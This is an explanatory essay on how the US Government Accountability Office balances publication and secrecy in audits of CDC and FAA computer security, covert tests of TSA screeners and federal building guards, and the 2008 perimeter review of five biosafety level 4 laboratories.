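The CDC did best at recovery, with written and fully tested plans for restoring all eight essential systems. But the backup site for six of them was in the same metropolitan area as the main site, so a single storm or power failure could disable both. Officials told GAO that a more distant site would cost too much, but they had not documented the analysis behind that decision.

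### How GAO described the weaknesses without naming the systems

For the public version, GAO deleted the names of the systems and networks, and any link between a weakness and a particular system. It also removed some technical details and an appendix that described the technical weaknesses and listed the 184 recommendations for fixing them. CDC officials then checked the draft to confirm that publishing it would not endanger the network.

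GAO grouped the findings it could publish under the five functions of NIST's cybersecurity framework: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. It disclosed, for example, that "two selected systems" ran outdated database software, but did not name them. GAO gave separate figures for technical weaknesses, such as a bad password setting, and for weaknesses in the security programme, which covers policies, training and planning.

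| Function | Technical weaknesses | Technical recommendations | Carried out by 3 August 2018 | Programme recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Protect | 85 | 161 | 89 | 1 |
| Detect | 8 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Respond | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 94 | 184 | 102 | 11 |

Protection accounts for most of the total partly because it covers access, encryption, configuration and patching. The figures are also not weighted by severity, so a reader cannot tell whether the 85 weaknesses in that row include one that would have let an intruder take over the network.

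CDC officials attributed at least 41 of the 94 technical weaknesses to insecure settings that the agency's own checks had missed. They blamed 20 on technical constraints, such as old software that might stop working if the CDC added a safeguard. At least 10 arose partly because staff did not know the rules or the solution. The CDC's list of people who needed specialist security training omitted all 18 administrators of four of the systems. Much of the problem was therefore poor routine security management, and GAO could publish these causes without helping anyone attack a particular machine.

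### What six months allowed GAO to add

Between the restricted and public versions, GAO examined how much the CDC had fixed, which the restricted report had not covered. The CDC sent GAO a status report on every recommendation. Where the CDC said it had finished a fix by 3 August 2018, the auditors checked by examining documents, testing or observing the safeguard, or interviewing the officials responsible.

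The CDC had fully carried out 102 of the 184 technical recommendations, or 55 per cent, and partly carried out another 20. It gave no evidence of having completed the other 62. It had partly carried out one of the 11 programme recommendations, by training the staff with major security duties, and had completed none. Overall, it had completed 52 per cent of the 195 recommendations.

The August check came only 44 days after GAO issued the restricted report, but the CDC had probably started work earlier. The auditors had visited in 2017, and the CDC would have heard their findings at the exit conference. GAO also attributed 14 of the 102 completed recommendations to the CDC retiring a system, an application process and some servers. The auditors checked the replacements for the old weaknesses.

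Counting completed repairs could overstate the progress of an agency that did the easy ones first. GAO partly addressed this by noting that the CDC's repairs included work on network boundaries and logging, which the restricted report had marked as especially vulnerable. As a rough comparison, by November 2018 agencies had carried out about 73 per cent of some 3,000 security recommendations GAO had made since 2010, according to a GAO figure reported by HSToday, a homeland security news site. Many of those agencies had had years to act, so the CDC's 55 per cent by August was a fast start.

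The CDC began repairs before GAO published a public version of the report, and told GAO that it had used the restricted version to speed up its part in a government-wide network monitoring programme.

The delay also helped the CDC's image. The restricted report's title included the words "Needs to Improve Its Program and Resolve Control Deficiencies", while the public report's title begins "Significant Progress Made". That is fair to an agency that acted quickly, but the public learned of the faults only alongside the repairs. Auditors found missing updates in April 2017, but the public did not learn of them until 20 months later, and the count of repairs was four and a half months out of date when GAO published it.

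The public record of the CDC's progress ends there. The CDC planned to finish the programme recommendations by July 2019 and all the technical ones by September 2020. GAO's web page for the audit describes a graph in which the number of open recommendations falls from 93 in August 2018 and keeps falling through 2020, but the later part of the line shows the CDC's 2018 plan rather than actual progress. The page gives no status for individual recommendations, so it does not show whether the CDC ever carried out the remaining 93.

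### The aviation audit

Leaders of the Senate and House committees that oversee the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked GAO to check how well the agency protected the country's air traffic control systems. GAO's *Information Security* (2015), numbered GAO-15-221, is the public version of the report. GAO divided its recommendations differently from how it later divided the CDC's. It printed 17 recommendations about the FAA's security programme in full. It put the other 168, which addressed 60 specific findings on access and configuration, in a report with limited distribution, so about 91 per cent of the recommendations were not public.

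GAO did name the five systems it had examined, out of more than 100:

- the telecommunications network that carries air traffic data
- a system that tracks aircraft by satellite positioning
- the main system for controlling flights between airports
- a gateway that feeds that system flight plans and weather data
- a system that forecasts congestion

The FAA may have had less reason than the CDC to hide the names of its systems, because they were large and well-known programmes. GAO still avoided linking most weaknesses to a named system, referring to "certain servers" or "one NAS [national airspace system] system". An exception was the telecommunications network, where GAO reported too many connections between the part that runs air traffic and the part that supports other work.

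Many of the FAA's faults resembled those at the CDC. Some systems lacked security updates released more than three years earlier, and some important servers were so old that the manufacturer no longer supported them. The FAA had missed the deadlines for 58 of its 147 planned repairs on four of the systems. Two of its offices also disagreed about which was responsible for securing air traffic systems.

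The public version showed how poorly the FAA could detect an attack. Of the 35 air traffic systems that used internet-type connections, 26 did not send security logs to the team responsible for spotting intrusions. The team's log database also could not search past a gap in the data. These details could have helped an intruder, but GAO published them after removing whatever the review had marked as sensitive. Publishing the problem also allowed GAO to make a public recommendation about it.

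Because the 17 recommendations were public, anyone could track their progress through GAO's updates, which are dated from August 2016 to fiscal year 2019. GAO eventually closed all of them as implemented, though in some cases the FAA had not done exactly what GAO asked. For example, GAO wanted the monitoring team to receive logs from every internet-connected air traffic system. By 2019, 23 of the 29 remaining systems sent logs. The FAA formally accepted the risk for the other six. Three of these had substitute safeguards, and the FAA planned to connect two and retire one.

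The same database has only one sentence on the FAA's progress with the 168 restricted recommendations. In an entry about meeting repair deadlines, GAO noted that the FAA had carried out "the majority" of them, which could mean anything from 85 to 167. Lawmakers had a better chance of getting an exact answer. A letter to the FAA's administrator, Michael Huerta, in Vote Smart's collection of politicians' public statements, asked for a full accounting of the 17 recommendations and apparently of the restricted ones too.

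### What readers can infer from the two audits

| | CDC | FAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted report | 20 June 2018 | GAO gave no date or number |
| Public version | 20 December 2018 | Dated 29 January 2015, released 2 March 2015 |
| Recommendations in the restricted report | 184 technical, 11 programme | 168 technical |
| Recommendations in the public version | No new ones; counts of all 195 and a summary of the programme ones | 17 programme, in full |
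| Known repairs | 102 technical by 3 August 2018 | All 17 public ones by fiscal year 2019, and "the majority" of the 168 |
| What a reader can infer | The kinds of weakness, and how much the CDC had fixed by one date | Which systems GAO examined, and what the FAA did about each public recommendation |
| What a reader cannot infer | Which system had which weakness, or whether the CDC fixed the rest | What most of the technical weaknesses were, or how many the FAA left open |

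The time between the restricted and public versions is known only for the CDC audit. GAO's summary of the FAA audit mentions the restricted recommendations in the present tense ("is recommending"), which suggests that GAO issued the two reports close together. That would also explain why the public version reported no repairs. The public FAA report came out nearly five weeks after its date. This delay matches the hold of up to 30 days that GAO allows members of Congress who request a report, and had nothing to do with secrecy. The 30 days ended on a Saturday, and GAO released the report the following Monday. GAO published the CDC report on the day it was dated.

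GAO made 184 technical recommendations after examining 24 systems at the CDC and 168 after examining five at the FAA. These totals do not show which agency had the weaker network, because they depend largely on how auditors divide the work into recommendations. Auditors made about two recommendations for each technical weakness at the CDC and nearly three for each finding at the FAA. An agency's repair rate over time is better evidence of its security, provided that GAO keeps publishing it.

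### The practice in 2025 and 2026

GAO still works this way. In September 2025 it issued a restricted report on how the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) protects health data, including data in the Million Veteran Program, a research collection with about a million participants. GAO found weaknesses in a system that supports the program and made 13 recommendations. It later published a version without the sensitive information, GAO-26-108651. As in the CDC audit, GAO also checked the agency's repairs and included the results in the public version.

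The VA had carried out nine of the 13 recommendations, according to TechTarget, a technology news publisher. TechTarget reported that the VA had secured the system's data in storage and in transit, but still had weaknesses in areas including user identity and access management. Because the list is so short, readers learn more from it than from the CDC's. They know that four recommendations remained open and which research programme they concerned, but not what GAO had asked the VA to do.

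GAO can also show progress on recommendations without publishing their text. *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations*, a letter of 28 January 2026 to the State Department, lists 95 open recommendations on information technology. Of these, 71 come from a restricted report of 19 November 2024 on the department's cybersecurity. GAO lists those only by number, such as "260-278" or "372".

The highest number on the list is 438, so the restricted report contained at least that many recommendations. If GAO numbered them in sequence, it had closed at least 367, or about 84 per cent, in 14 months. This fits GAO's remark that the State Department had addressed "hundreds" of recommendations over the past year. GAO sometimes closes a recommendation that an agency has not carried out, so the department may have carried out fewer than 367. The department had also sent evidence to close the remaining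 71, and GAO was still checking that evidence when it wrote the letter.

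## Covert tests of airport checkpoints and federal building guards

GAO's auditors examined the CDC's and the FAA's computers with the agencies' knowledge. For some audits of physical security, GAO runs covert tests, in which its investigators try to carry forbidden items past the guards. The results are easy to understand, because the guards either find the item or miss it, and this makes it harder to decide what to publish. In the CDC audit, GAO could delete the technical detail and print the totals, but in a covert test the total may be the most sensitive fact. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees both airport screeners and the guards at federal buildings, has classified the screeners' failure rate, while GAO has published the guards' failure rate.

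### Bomb components at 19 airports

In August 2006 British authorities uncovered an alleged plot to blow up transatlantic airliners. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the DHS agency that screens air passengers in the United States, responded by restricting what they could carry on board. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform asked GAO to test whether gaps remained. Kutz and Cooney (2007) presented the results at a public hearing on 15 November 2007 in their testimony, *Aviation Security* (GAO-08-48T). Gregory Kutz ran GAO's special investigations unit.

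The investigators found instructions for the devices on the internet and bought the components in shops and online for less than $150. Tests at a national laboratory and with a law enforcement organisation near Washington showed that the devices could severely damage an aircraft. Between March and June 2007, pairs of investigators went through checkpoints at 19 airports. They got the components of several explosive devices and one incendiary device past the officers and onto flights.

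Kutz and Cooney told the committee that the investigators had succeeded, but didn't say at how many of the 19 airports, or whether an officer ever found a component. They were "confident" that the investigators could have evaded officers at other airports too, which suggests that few attempts failed. But this was a judgement rather than a statistical result, because GAO had not chosen the airports to represent the country.

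The testimony gave more detail about causes. In most cases the officers appeared to follow their procedures and use their equipment properly. One officer would not let an investigator take a bottle of medicated shampoo through because it had no label, but a banned component passed through the same checkpoint undetected. The investigators had spotted the weakness beforehand by reading public information about TSA's policies. Some of the fault lay in the rules, so retraining the officers would not have been enough. GAO noticed no difference between TSA's own officers and the private screeners who work at some airports.

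The testimony left out what the devices were made of and how the investigators hid them, because TSA had classified those details. TSA also treated the weaknesses in its policies, the airports that used private screeners, and GAO's exact suggestions for improvement as Sensitive Security Information. GAO gave the suggestions only in general terms, such as less predictable searches and better detection equipment, and did not name any of the 19 airports. It ran the tests under inspectors general's standards for investigations, not the Yellow Book, but still disclosed what it had left out and who had required the omissions.

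The day after the hearing, GAO added a link to video footage of its tests of the devices. The footage showed what the devices did but not what they contained.

GAO briefed TSA officials on its findings on 16 August and 5 September, before making them public. The officials acknowledged weaknesses in staff, procedures and technology. They did not disagree with GAO's suggestions in principle but promised only to examine them closely. GAO had already tested 21 airports and reported on them in March 2006. That report is classified, and TSA authorised only a limited public discussion of it.

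The hearing embarrassed DHS just before the Thanksgiving travel season. AviationPros' *Airport tests reveal major security flaws* reported the frustration of Bennie Thompson, then chair of the House homeland security committee, who warned that anyone at TSA who undermined covert testing was "undermining aviation security as a whole". Twelve years later, GAO published evidence that TSA's own tests were not always covert.

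### Judging TSA's tests without the failure rate

TSA runs thousands of covert tests a year, far more than GAO could. Senators and representatives from both parties asked GAO to check how well TSA ran them and what it did with the results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (GAO-19-374, 2019) is the public version of a classified report issued on 10 January 2019. GAO and DHS prepared the public version from February to April.

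DHS had classified the test results, including the detection rates (the percentage of tests in which screeners catch the test item). It also protected details of screening procedures, risk assessments and the results for individual airports. GAO therefore could not make its usual statement that the public and full versions had the same objectives. It disclosed that the public version omitted the part of one objective that covered what the tests had found.

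GAO could still assess the tests because TSA runs many of them twice. Staff at each airport carry out tests using scenarios that headquarters assigns. Teams from headquarters then repeat some of those scenarios at the airports. Screeners are less likely to recognise the headquarters teams, so TSA treats the teams' results as more accurate. TSA doubts the local result if the two detection rates differ by more than a fixed, secret number of percentage points.

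GAO calculated both rates from about 12,000 tests in fiscal year 2017 and about 3,600 in the first half of 2018, which it divided into three six-month periods. In every period, checkpoint screeners did worse against the headquarters teams, and the gap was larger than TSA allowed. The gap for checked baggage tests stayed within the limit.

The public version therefore shows that the airports' own figures made checkpoint screening look better than it was, but not by how much, or whether the true rate was good or terrible. It would read the same whether the rate fell from 95 to 80 per cent or from 35 to 20 per cent.

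The airports' rate mattered because TSA reported it every quarter to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and performance. TSA had reason to distrust its local tests before this audit, because screeners performed worse when a contractor repeated the tests in 2015. In October 2018, during the audit, TSA told the budget office that it was assessing the quality of the results and expected to have new measures by fiscal year 2020.

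GAO's auditors watched 26 tests at five airports. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint, which may have alerted the screeners. At another, a screener told the auditors that staff often recognized local tests because the testers kept using the same bag. About 80 local teams assemble their own test items, so some tests are harder than others.

Readers can infer something about the classified results from the published details. Screeners passed all three local tests that the auditors watched. The auditors also watched 19 headquarters tests and saw "numerous failures", but the exact number is classified. Twenty-two tests are too few to establish a failure rate, though the difference between the local and headquarters results fits the national pattern.

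The audit also cast doubt on TSA's explanations for failures. After each failed test, the tester records whether the screener did not know the procedure, performed it badly or gave it too little importance. Testers chose one cause more often than the other two, and those whom GAO observed said they chose it by default after ruling out the others. GAO could not publish which cause it was, so readers cannot tell whether the records portray screeners as untrained or careless.

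A separate TSA office, Inspection, did better. It looks for weaknesses in the whole screening system, including the machines and the rules. It hired staff with expertise in statistics, selected airports at random and limited how soon its testers could return to the same one. It ran 280 tests of one scenario. GAO found that Inspection's two completed reports generally followed good practice. The office that ran the airports' tests chose its scenarios mainly by professional judgement, without consulting TSA's annual assessment of the most likely attacks.

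### Nine vulnerabilities and a hearing

Inspection had sent nine vulnerabilities to a TSA process, created in 2015, that assigns each one to an office to fix. By September 2018, none had been formally resolved through that process, and three had waited between four and seven months for TSA to assign an office. This finding attracted the most attention in Congress, and it could be reported without disclosing a detection rate.

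The opening statement at a U.S. House hearing in June 2019 repeated this finding and added, "Not one over the past four years." That was a little harsh, because TSA had closed one of the nine vulnerabilities after two years, when the responsible office changed its policy, though GAO did not credit the process for this. Only three of the nine directly concerned checkpoints or checked baggage, and TSA had introduced interim measures for some of the others while it worked on permanent solutions. GAO still considered the delay serious because some of the vulnerabilities affected the whole aviation system.

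GAO made nine recommendations, and DHS agreed with all of them. GAO reported that by the June hearing DHS had revised the rules of the process to add time frames and milestones. Elijah Cummings, who had co-signed the request for the audit, sponsored a bill on the same subject. According to PolicyRisk's *Covert Testing and Risk Mitigation Improvement Act of 2019* (2019), the bill would have required TSA to run at least three covert testing projects a year to find systemic vulnerabilities and to set up a system for fixing them.

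The DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, also tests checkpoints covertly. In testimony the same month, DHS OIG (2019) described four rounds of these tests since 2014 and, in a heading, called the problems "Persistent and Troubling". By 2019, both watchdogs had publicly reported serious faults in checkpoint screening, but neither had published an official failure rate.

### The guards at federal buildings

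The Federal Protective Service (FPS), another part of DHS, protects about 9,000 federal buildings. It relies on more than 13,000 guards who work for private security companies. The guards cost almost $1.7 billion in fiscal year 2024, about three-quarters of the service's budget.

In early 2024, GAO investigators ran 27 tests at 14 buildings that house offices open to the public, such as Social Security and tax offices. In each test they tried to bring in a police baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife, and the guards missed the item in 13 of the tests. GAO published these figures on 11 March 2025 in *Federal Protective Service* (GAO-25-108085), the public version of a report it had issued six weeks earlier with the marking "law-enforcement sensitive".

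GAO disclosed that 11 of the 14 buildings were high-risk, that the 14 were in six of the service's 11 regions, and that several companies supplied the guards. It did not name the buildings or their cities, or give results by building, region or company, so nobody could use the report to choose the easiest target or to learn about the guards at a particular Social Security office.

GAO wrote only that it had "removed information deemed sensitive", without saying what kind, so this disclosure is less informative than the one in the TSA audit. The guards' failure rate was public before the restricted report existed, since GAO (2024) had announced in testimony on 23 July 2024 that guards failed about half the tests.

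With only 27 tests, the rate is a rough guide. GAO did not pick the buildings at random, and even if it had, the true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere between a third and two-thirds. FPS's own tests provide better evidence, and their results were similar. GAO obtained records of 529 internal tests from fiscal years 2020 to 2023 and discarded 41 that were unclear or did not describe a real test. Guards missed the item in about half of the remaining 488.

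Because GAO had published an earlier result, readers can compare the guards' performance over time.

| Tests | Number of tests | Guards found the item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FPS's own, reported by GAO in 2010 | 53 | 18 (34%) |
| FPS's own, fiscal years 2020 to 2023 | 488 | About half |
| GAO's, early 2024 | 27 | 14 (52%) |

The guards seem to have improved since 2010, but the earlier and recent tests are hard to compare. The earlier tests took place in only six regions and included guns and knives, and FPS did not begin using a standard test kit in every region until 2022. GAO also found that the recent records did not reliably show which items testers had used, so the 488 tests cannot be used to calculate separate miss rates for bombs and batons.

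GAO investigators smuggled items into federal buildings in about half of their tests. FEDagent's *New Scrutiny on Protecting Federal Buildings* instead reported that they had smuggled items into about half the buildings. GAO tested most of the buildings more than once, so guards at the same entrance could have caught an item in one test and missed one in another.

In May 2026 GAO published worse results for medical facilities run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Its investigators brought a prohibited weapon into 30 facilities, and staff did not detect it at any of them, according to Becker's *VA security failed all 30 covert weapons tests*. Two of the 30 had metal detectors. Government Executive (2026) reported that investigators also got into non-public areas, including treatment rooms, at eight of 16 facilities. The VA told Becker's that it had identified many of the problems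 in early 2025 and had since reorganised its police.

### Whether officials should publish failure rates

In the 2019 report, GAO explained that DHS had classified the rates and that GAO had to protect them, but not why disclosure would be dangerous. The usual reason for secrecy is that an attacker could use the rates to estimate his chances. Someone planning to carry a bomb onto an aircraft may give up if he thinks the screeners will probably catch him, and a low published detection rate would remove that fear. Regular publication would also show him whether a new machine or procedure had worked. Rates for each airport or type of item would be even more dangerous, because they would help him choose where and how to attack.

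That argument is much weaker for a national average, because an attacker could not use it to identify a weak checkpoint or an item that screeners miss. TSA also allowed GAO to disclose publicly in 2007 that investigators had boarded flights with bomb components that cost under $150. A percentage seems unlikely to encourage an attacker more than that account did. TSA could reply that the 2007 tests concerned particular weaknesses that it could then fix, whereas an official rate describes screening as it is now.

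The risk is also lower at a government office than at an airport. A baton in a tax office could injure people, but a bomb on an aircraft could kill everyone on board. Visitors to an office can see some of its security. For example, a person who forgets that he is carrying pepper spray learns whether the guard notices it. These factors may explain why one department treated the two rates so differently, though its own testers also try to get explosives past the guards.

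The case for publication is that voters, passengers and staff in the buildings can judge whether the protection they pay for works and whether it improves, as they can for the guards from the 2010 figure. Members of Congress can ask to read the airport rates in the classified report, but they cannot quote them in a public hearing. A member who wants to embarrass TSA into acting has to rely on what GAO could publish, such as the nine unresolved vulnerabilities.

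However, publishing detection rates could make the tests less reliable. TSA already had local results that looked too good when only officials saw them. If newspapers ranked agencies by their detection rates, managers would have a stronger motive to warn guards about tests. Based on the GAO audit, a partial solution would be to publish a rate only if people from outside the building ran the tests, and to have an auditor check them.

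The best evidence that publicity leads agencies to fix security weaknesses comes from 2009. In July, GAO testified that its investigators had carried bomb components past the guards into federal buildings. GAO noted in 2025 that the Federal Protective Service (FPS) had responded by starting its own covert testing programme. GAO's *Homeland Security* reported in 2010 that FPS had also increased its inspections of guards, but that a new computer system for tracking their training was already having problems.

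Results since the 2024 tests have been poorer. The service's director, Kris Cline, told a House subcommittee that fixing detection was "a big priority for us right now". The House then voted 402 to 0 for a bill that would require FPS to collect and analyse its test results in a standard way, Government Executive (2025) reported. Guards who failed a test would get training aimed at the cause of the failure, according to FEDweek's *House passes measures on security space sharing in federal buildings*.

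GAO had recommended both steps because FPS's records were of little use for improving performance. FPS recorded "human factor" as the reason for more than 80 per cent of failures, and the companies assigned different training for similar failures. DHS agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, three of which concerned the tests. But GAO still listed all four as open after reviewing what FPS and DHS sent it in May 2026. For example, FPS had sent a memo promising to analyse its test data, but had not explained how or named who would do it. More than a year after GAO published the rate, its publication had led to promises and a House vote, but GAO's update contains no newer rate to show whether guards catch more.

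TSA fixed some problems without publishing its detection rate. In 2016 it analysed secret test results and found that X-ray operators had trouble with certain kinds of object. It tried out new rules for screening carry-on bags, found that detection improved, and introduced the rules nationwide. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2020) found that TSA had also updated its screener training to address risks that covert tests had revealed. DHS received the 2019 audit's recommendations in a classified report in January, before the public saw them, so publication cannot fully explain the new time frames either.

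Secrecy does harm when it keeps the results from the people who must act on them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that DHS had limited access to a key finding from the inspector general's latest checkpoint tests to 13 people, including three members of Congress but no one from TSA's leadership. Nearly five months after the audit, the inspector general was still waiting for a formal response, although former secretary Kristi Noem had testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations.

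Delaying publication of airport test results might satisfy both sides. TSA could publish a national rate several years after the tests, once it had fixed the faults they revealed, and keep the results for individual airports and items secret. The rates GAO calculated for fiscal year 2017 are now nine years old, and the bag-screening rules have changed since that year began. TSA would have to be sure that none of the old weaknesses remained, which would be difficult to promise because it has taken up to seven months just to decide who should fix a weakness.

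## The 2008 check of laboratories holding the deadliest pathogens

In 2008 GAO published a security check of all five US laboratories then working at biosafety level 4, the highest of four containment levels, which scientists need for the most dangerous organisms, such as the Ebola virus. GAO visited every lab and called them Lab A to Lab E in the report. With only five labs, their identities were harder to hide than those of the 14 buildings in GAO's covert tests of federal buildings, which were chosen from about 9,000. The Associated Press named the two labs with the weakest security on the day GAO released the report.

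### Who ran the laboratories and how GAO got in

Rhodes (2007), then GAO's chief technologist, told a House subcommittee in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* that for most of the previous 50 years the only US sites with level 4 laboratories were the Army's at Fort Detrick in Maryland and the CDC's in Atlanta. In the 1990s Georgia State University, also in Atlanta, built the first one at a university, and a private foundation built one in San Antonio. By 2008 the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston was running a fifth. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, Congress and the administration paid for many more. Rhodes counted 15 that were working, under construction or planned.

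The House Energy and Commerce Committee was investigating this expansion. In June 2007, lightning had cut the power for an hour at the CDC's newest level 4 laboratory, which shut down the negative air pressure that helps keep organisms inside. The committee's leaders asked GAO to check how well the five working laboratories protected their perimeters.

GAO reached the non-federal laboratories through the federal programme that regulated them. All five had registered with the CDC because they held "select agents", organisms and toxins that the government lists as severe threats. Registered laboratories must let the CDC and the Department of Agriculture inspect them without notice, according to a 2009 GAO report on high-containment laboratories. GAO wrote to the CDC about its work on 22 January 2008, read the CDC's inspection reports and each laboratory's risk assessment and security plan,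 and then visited the sites.

GAO's *Biosafety Laboratories* (2008, GAO-08-1092) cites no legal power to enter a private or university laboratory and records no refusal, so the laboratories evidently let the auditors in. The laboratories may have seen little choice, since they needed the CDC's approval to keep their organisms and a House committee was already asking questions. The audit did not test whether GAO could have entered without their consent, which would matter for a review of AI developers.

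### The 15 controls

GAO's special investigations unit, which had tested airport checkpoints the year before, checked the laboratories for 15 controls. The investigators chose the controls based on their experience and commonly accepted principles of physical security. They had used the same survey at other sites.

According to GAO, a good perimeter has to deter, detect and delay intruders and deny them entry. One control rarely does all four. A fence only slows a determined intruder, so it needs an alarm. The alarm works best when linked to cameras, and the cameras help only if someone in a control centre is watching them and can send guards.

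| Control | Purpose | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outer boundary, such as a fence | Keep unauthorised people away | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open space between boundary and laboratory | Limit damage from a bomb | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Vehicle barriers | Stop ramming and car bombs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Loading docks outside the main building's footprint | Keep delivery vehicles away from the building | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
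| No outside window giving direct access | Remove a weak point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Command and control centre | Direct the response from one place | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cameras monitored by that centre | Show activity as it happens | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Intrusion alarms linked to the cameras | Show guards what set off an alarm | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cameras on every outside entrance | Identify intruders quickly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
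| Perimeter lighting | Deter intruders and help guards see | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible armed guards at all public entrances | Deter and stop intruders | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Roving armed patrols | Deter and detect intruders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| X-ray and metal-detecting machines at entrances | Find weapons and dangerous materials | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Vehicle screening | Check drivers and vehicles | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
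| Visitor screening | Identify and record visitors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 14 | 15 | 3 | 13 | 4 |

The totals give every control equal weight, although a fence probably matters more than the location of the loading dock. They also show only whether a control existed. GAO did not test whether the alarms or guards worked, and it did not visit at night, so it relied on the laboratories' own officials for the row on lighting. It left out the locks and access rules inside the buildings, computer security and the threat from insiders. The last omission was serious because in July 2008 a scientist at the Army's laboratory killed himself as prosecutors prepared to charge him with the anthrax murders.

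Labs A and B stood in fenced complexes with armed guards at the gates, and both had reinforced their fences with airline cable. Lab A sent every truck through a single gate with an X-ray machine. It lacked only one control, an alarm system linked to its cameras. Its officials later told GAO they had installed one, but GAO did not verify this. Lab D, deep inside a complex of buildings, was already building a station to inspect vehicles.

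Lab C was in a city and open to the public, with few barriers. While the investigators were there, a pedestrian walked into the building through an unguarded loading dock. Lab C was one of the four laboratories with roving armed patrols, so a "Yes" in the table does not mean that a security control was enough to keep people out.

GAO called Lab E's guard houses antiquated. The road had a single arm gate, and the guards were unarmed, though one armed supervisor patrolled the site. An outside company monitored the alarms remotely and could not see what had set them off. A window looked into the room where scientists handled the organisms.

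### No rule required the controls

The CDC had approved the security plans of both weak laboratories. Its regulations required a plan good enough to prevent theft, loss or release, based on a risk assessment that the laboratory's own staff could write. The regulations did not mention fences or guards. The three strong laboratories also had to satisfy the federal agencies that owned or controlled them. Security officials at Labs C and E told GAO that their managers had little incentive to spend more because the laboratories already met the CDC's requirements. Some also mentioned tight budgets.

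GAO recommended that the CDC require specific perimeter controls at every level 4 laboratory. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, agreed that perimeter security helps deter theft but did not commit to a rule. It replied that the laboratories' controls differed because their risks did, and that a presidential order directed agencies to set performance goals rather than prescribe methods. Its regulations already contained more than 20 security requirements, such as locked freezers and inventories of the organisms. HHS also asked what research supported the 15 controls and whether anyone had peer-reviewed them. GAO cited no research and answered that many of the controls were common sense.

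The argument about risk had some force. Georgia State's laboratory studied B virus, according to CIDRAP News' *GAO says tighter security needed at two BSL-4 labs* (2008). The virus does little harm to macaque monkeys but can kill a person who does not get prompt treatment. It is a less obvious target for a terrorist than Ebola. HHS could hardly have published that point, though, because naming the virus would have identified the laboratory. A lower risk also does not explain an unguarded loading dock, and HHS did not comment on the specific weaknesses GAO had found.

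### How the Associated Press identified the weak laboratories

GAO left out the laboratories' names because HHS asked it to for security reasons. It dated the report 17 September 2008 and released it on 16 October, after the hold that GAO allows its congressional requesters. The Associated Press wrote its story before the release. The copy on the security industry site SecurityInfoWatch, *Security lax at high-level research facilities* (2008), identifies the laboratories with weak security as Georgia State's and the one run by the Southwest Foundation for Biomedical Research in San Antonio. It also names the other three.

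The Associated Press said only that the report had enough detail for its reporters "and others knowledgeable about such labs" to work out where the laboratories were. Georgia State's spokeswoman would not confirm that its laboratory was one of them, but told the AP that the university was already improving security. Kenneth Trevett, president of the San Antonio foundation, said, "The GAO would like us to do some fairly significant things." Two days later Georgia State said publicly that it had added many controls since GAO's assessment and was dealing with the remaining problems.

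The story also went further than the evidence. It opened by claiming that intruders could "easily break into" the two laboratories, which GAO had not tried to do. It also reported that investigators had called the San Antonio laboratory the most vulnerable of the five. GAO had called it "one of the weakest", and Lab C had one fewer control than San Antonio.

### Why the letters hid so little

GAO had itself published a list of candidates a year earlier. Rhodes's testimony included a map of known level 4 laboratories, showing each one's name and city and whether it was operating yet. The trade newsletter Bioterrorism Watch reprinted it in the spring of 2008 as *Known BSL-4 Labs and Some of the Major BSL-3 Labs* (2008).

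A reader who knows only the five laboratories' names has ten possible weak pairs to choose from, and each laboratory has a two-in-five chance of being weak. But GAO also wrote that two of the five belonged to the federal government, and that the three strong ones all had to meet extra rules from federal agencies that owned or controlled them. The Army's and the CDC's laboratories fitted that description. The weak pair therefore had to come from Georgia State, San Antonio and Galveston, which leaves three possible pairs and raises the chance for each of these laboratories to two in three.

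The site descriptions made the laboratories even easier to identify. A city laboratory open to the public is more likely to be a downtown university than a foundation with guard houses and a gate across its road. Most of what GAO described can also be seen from outside, so anyone willing to visit three sites could have matched the descriptions to the buildings.

Another weakness of the letters is that a laboratory could expose the others by telling the truth about itself. Once a reader knows that Galveston's security was strong, only Georgia State and San Antonio remain as possible weak laboratories. The Galveston university had good reason to share the news, and UTMB's *High-security research labs not so high security* (2008), a notice on its website, pointed out that the Associated Press had listed the university among the laboratories with "impressive" security.

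GAO added another clue in its 2009 follow-up, when it described Lab B as a military facility. Only one of the five was.

An unnamed site is harder to identify when more places fit what the public knows about it. Hundreds or thousands of places probably fit in the case of the federal buildings, but even a report with no site descriptions would have left only three candidates for the two unnamed laboratories. The same reasoning applies to the four AI platforms that GAO labelled with letters in 2026.

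GAO could have put the table and the site descriptions in a restricted report and published only the finding that the CDC's rules set no minimum. The recommendation would have made sense without those details. GAO could also have waited for repairs, as it later did with the CDC's computer network. The case for publishing is that the loading dock and the window made an abstract gap in the regulations easy to understand, and that both laboratories promised improvements as soon as reporters called. Some of the work at Georgia State had begun before then, so publicity was not responsible for all of it.

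HHS decided that the laboratories' names needed protection, but the laboratories at risk from disclosure were at a university and a private foundation. The San Antonio laboratory's head of research operations later complained that its officials never had a chance to respond to the 2008 report and correct "inaccuracies". GAO had discussed its findings with officials at the end of each visit, but the comments on the draft came from HHS. A federal agency in the same position would have had at least a week to object in writing.

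### What the laboratories had fixed by 2009

Two Republican senators, Susan Collins and Tom Coburn, asked GAO for an update, and its investigators went back to Labs C and E in early 2009. GAO released the results on 6 August in *Biosafety Laboratories* (2009), numbered GAO-09-851. The Associated Press again had the report early, this time a day before the public, according to its story as carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

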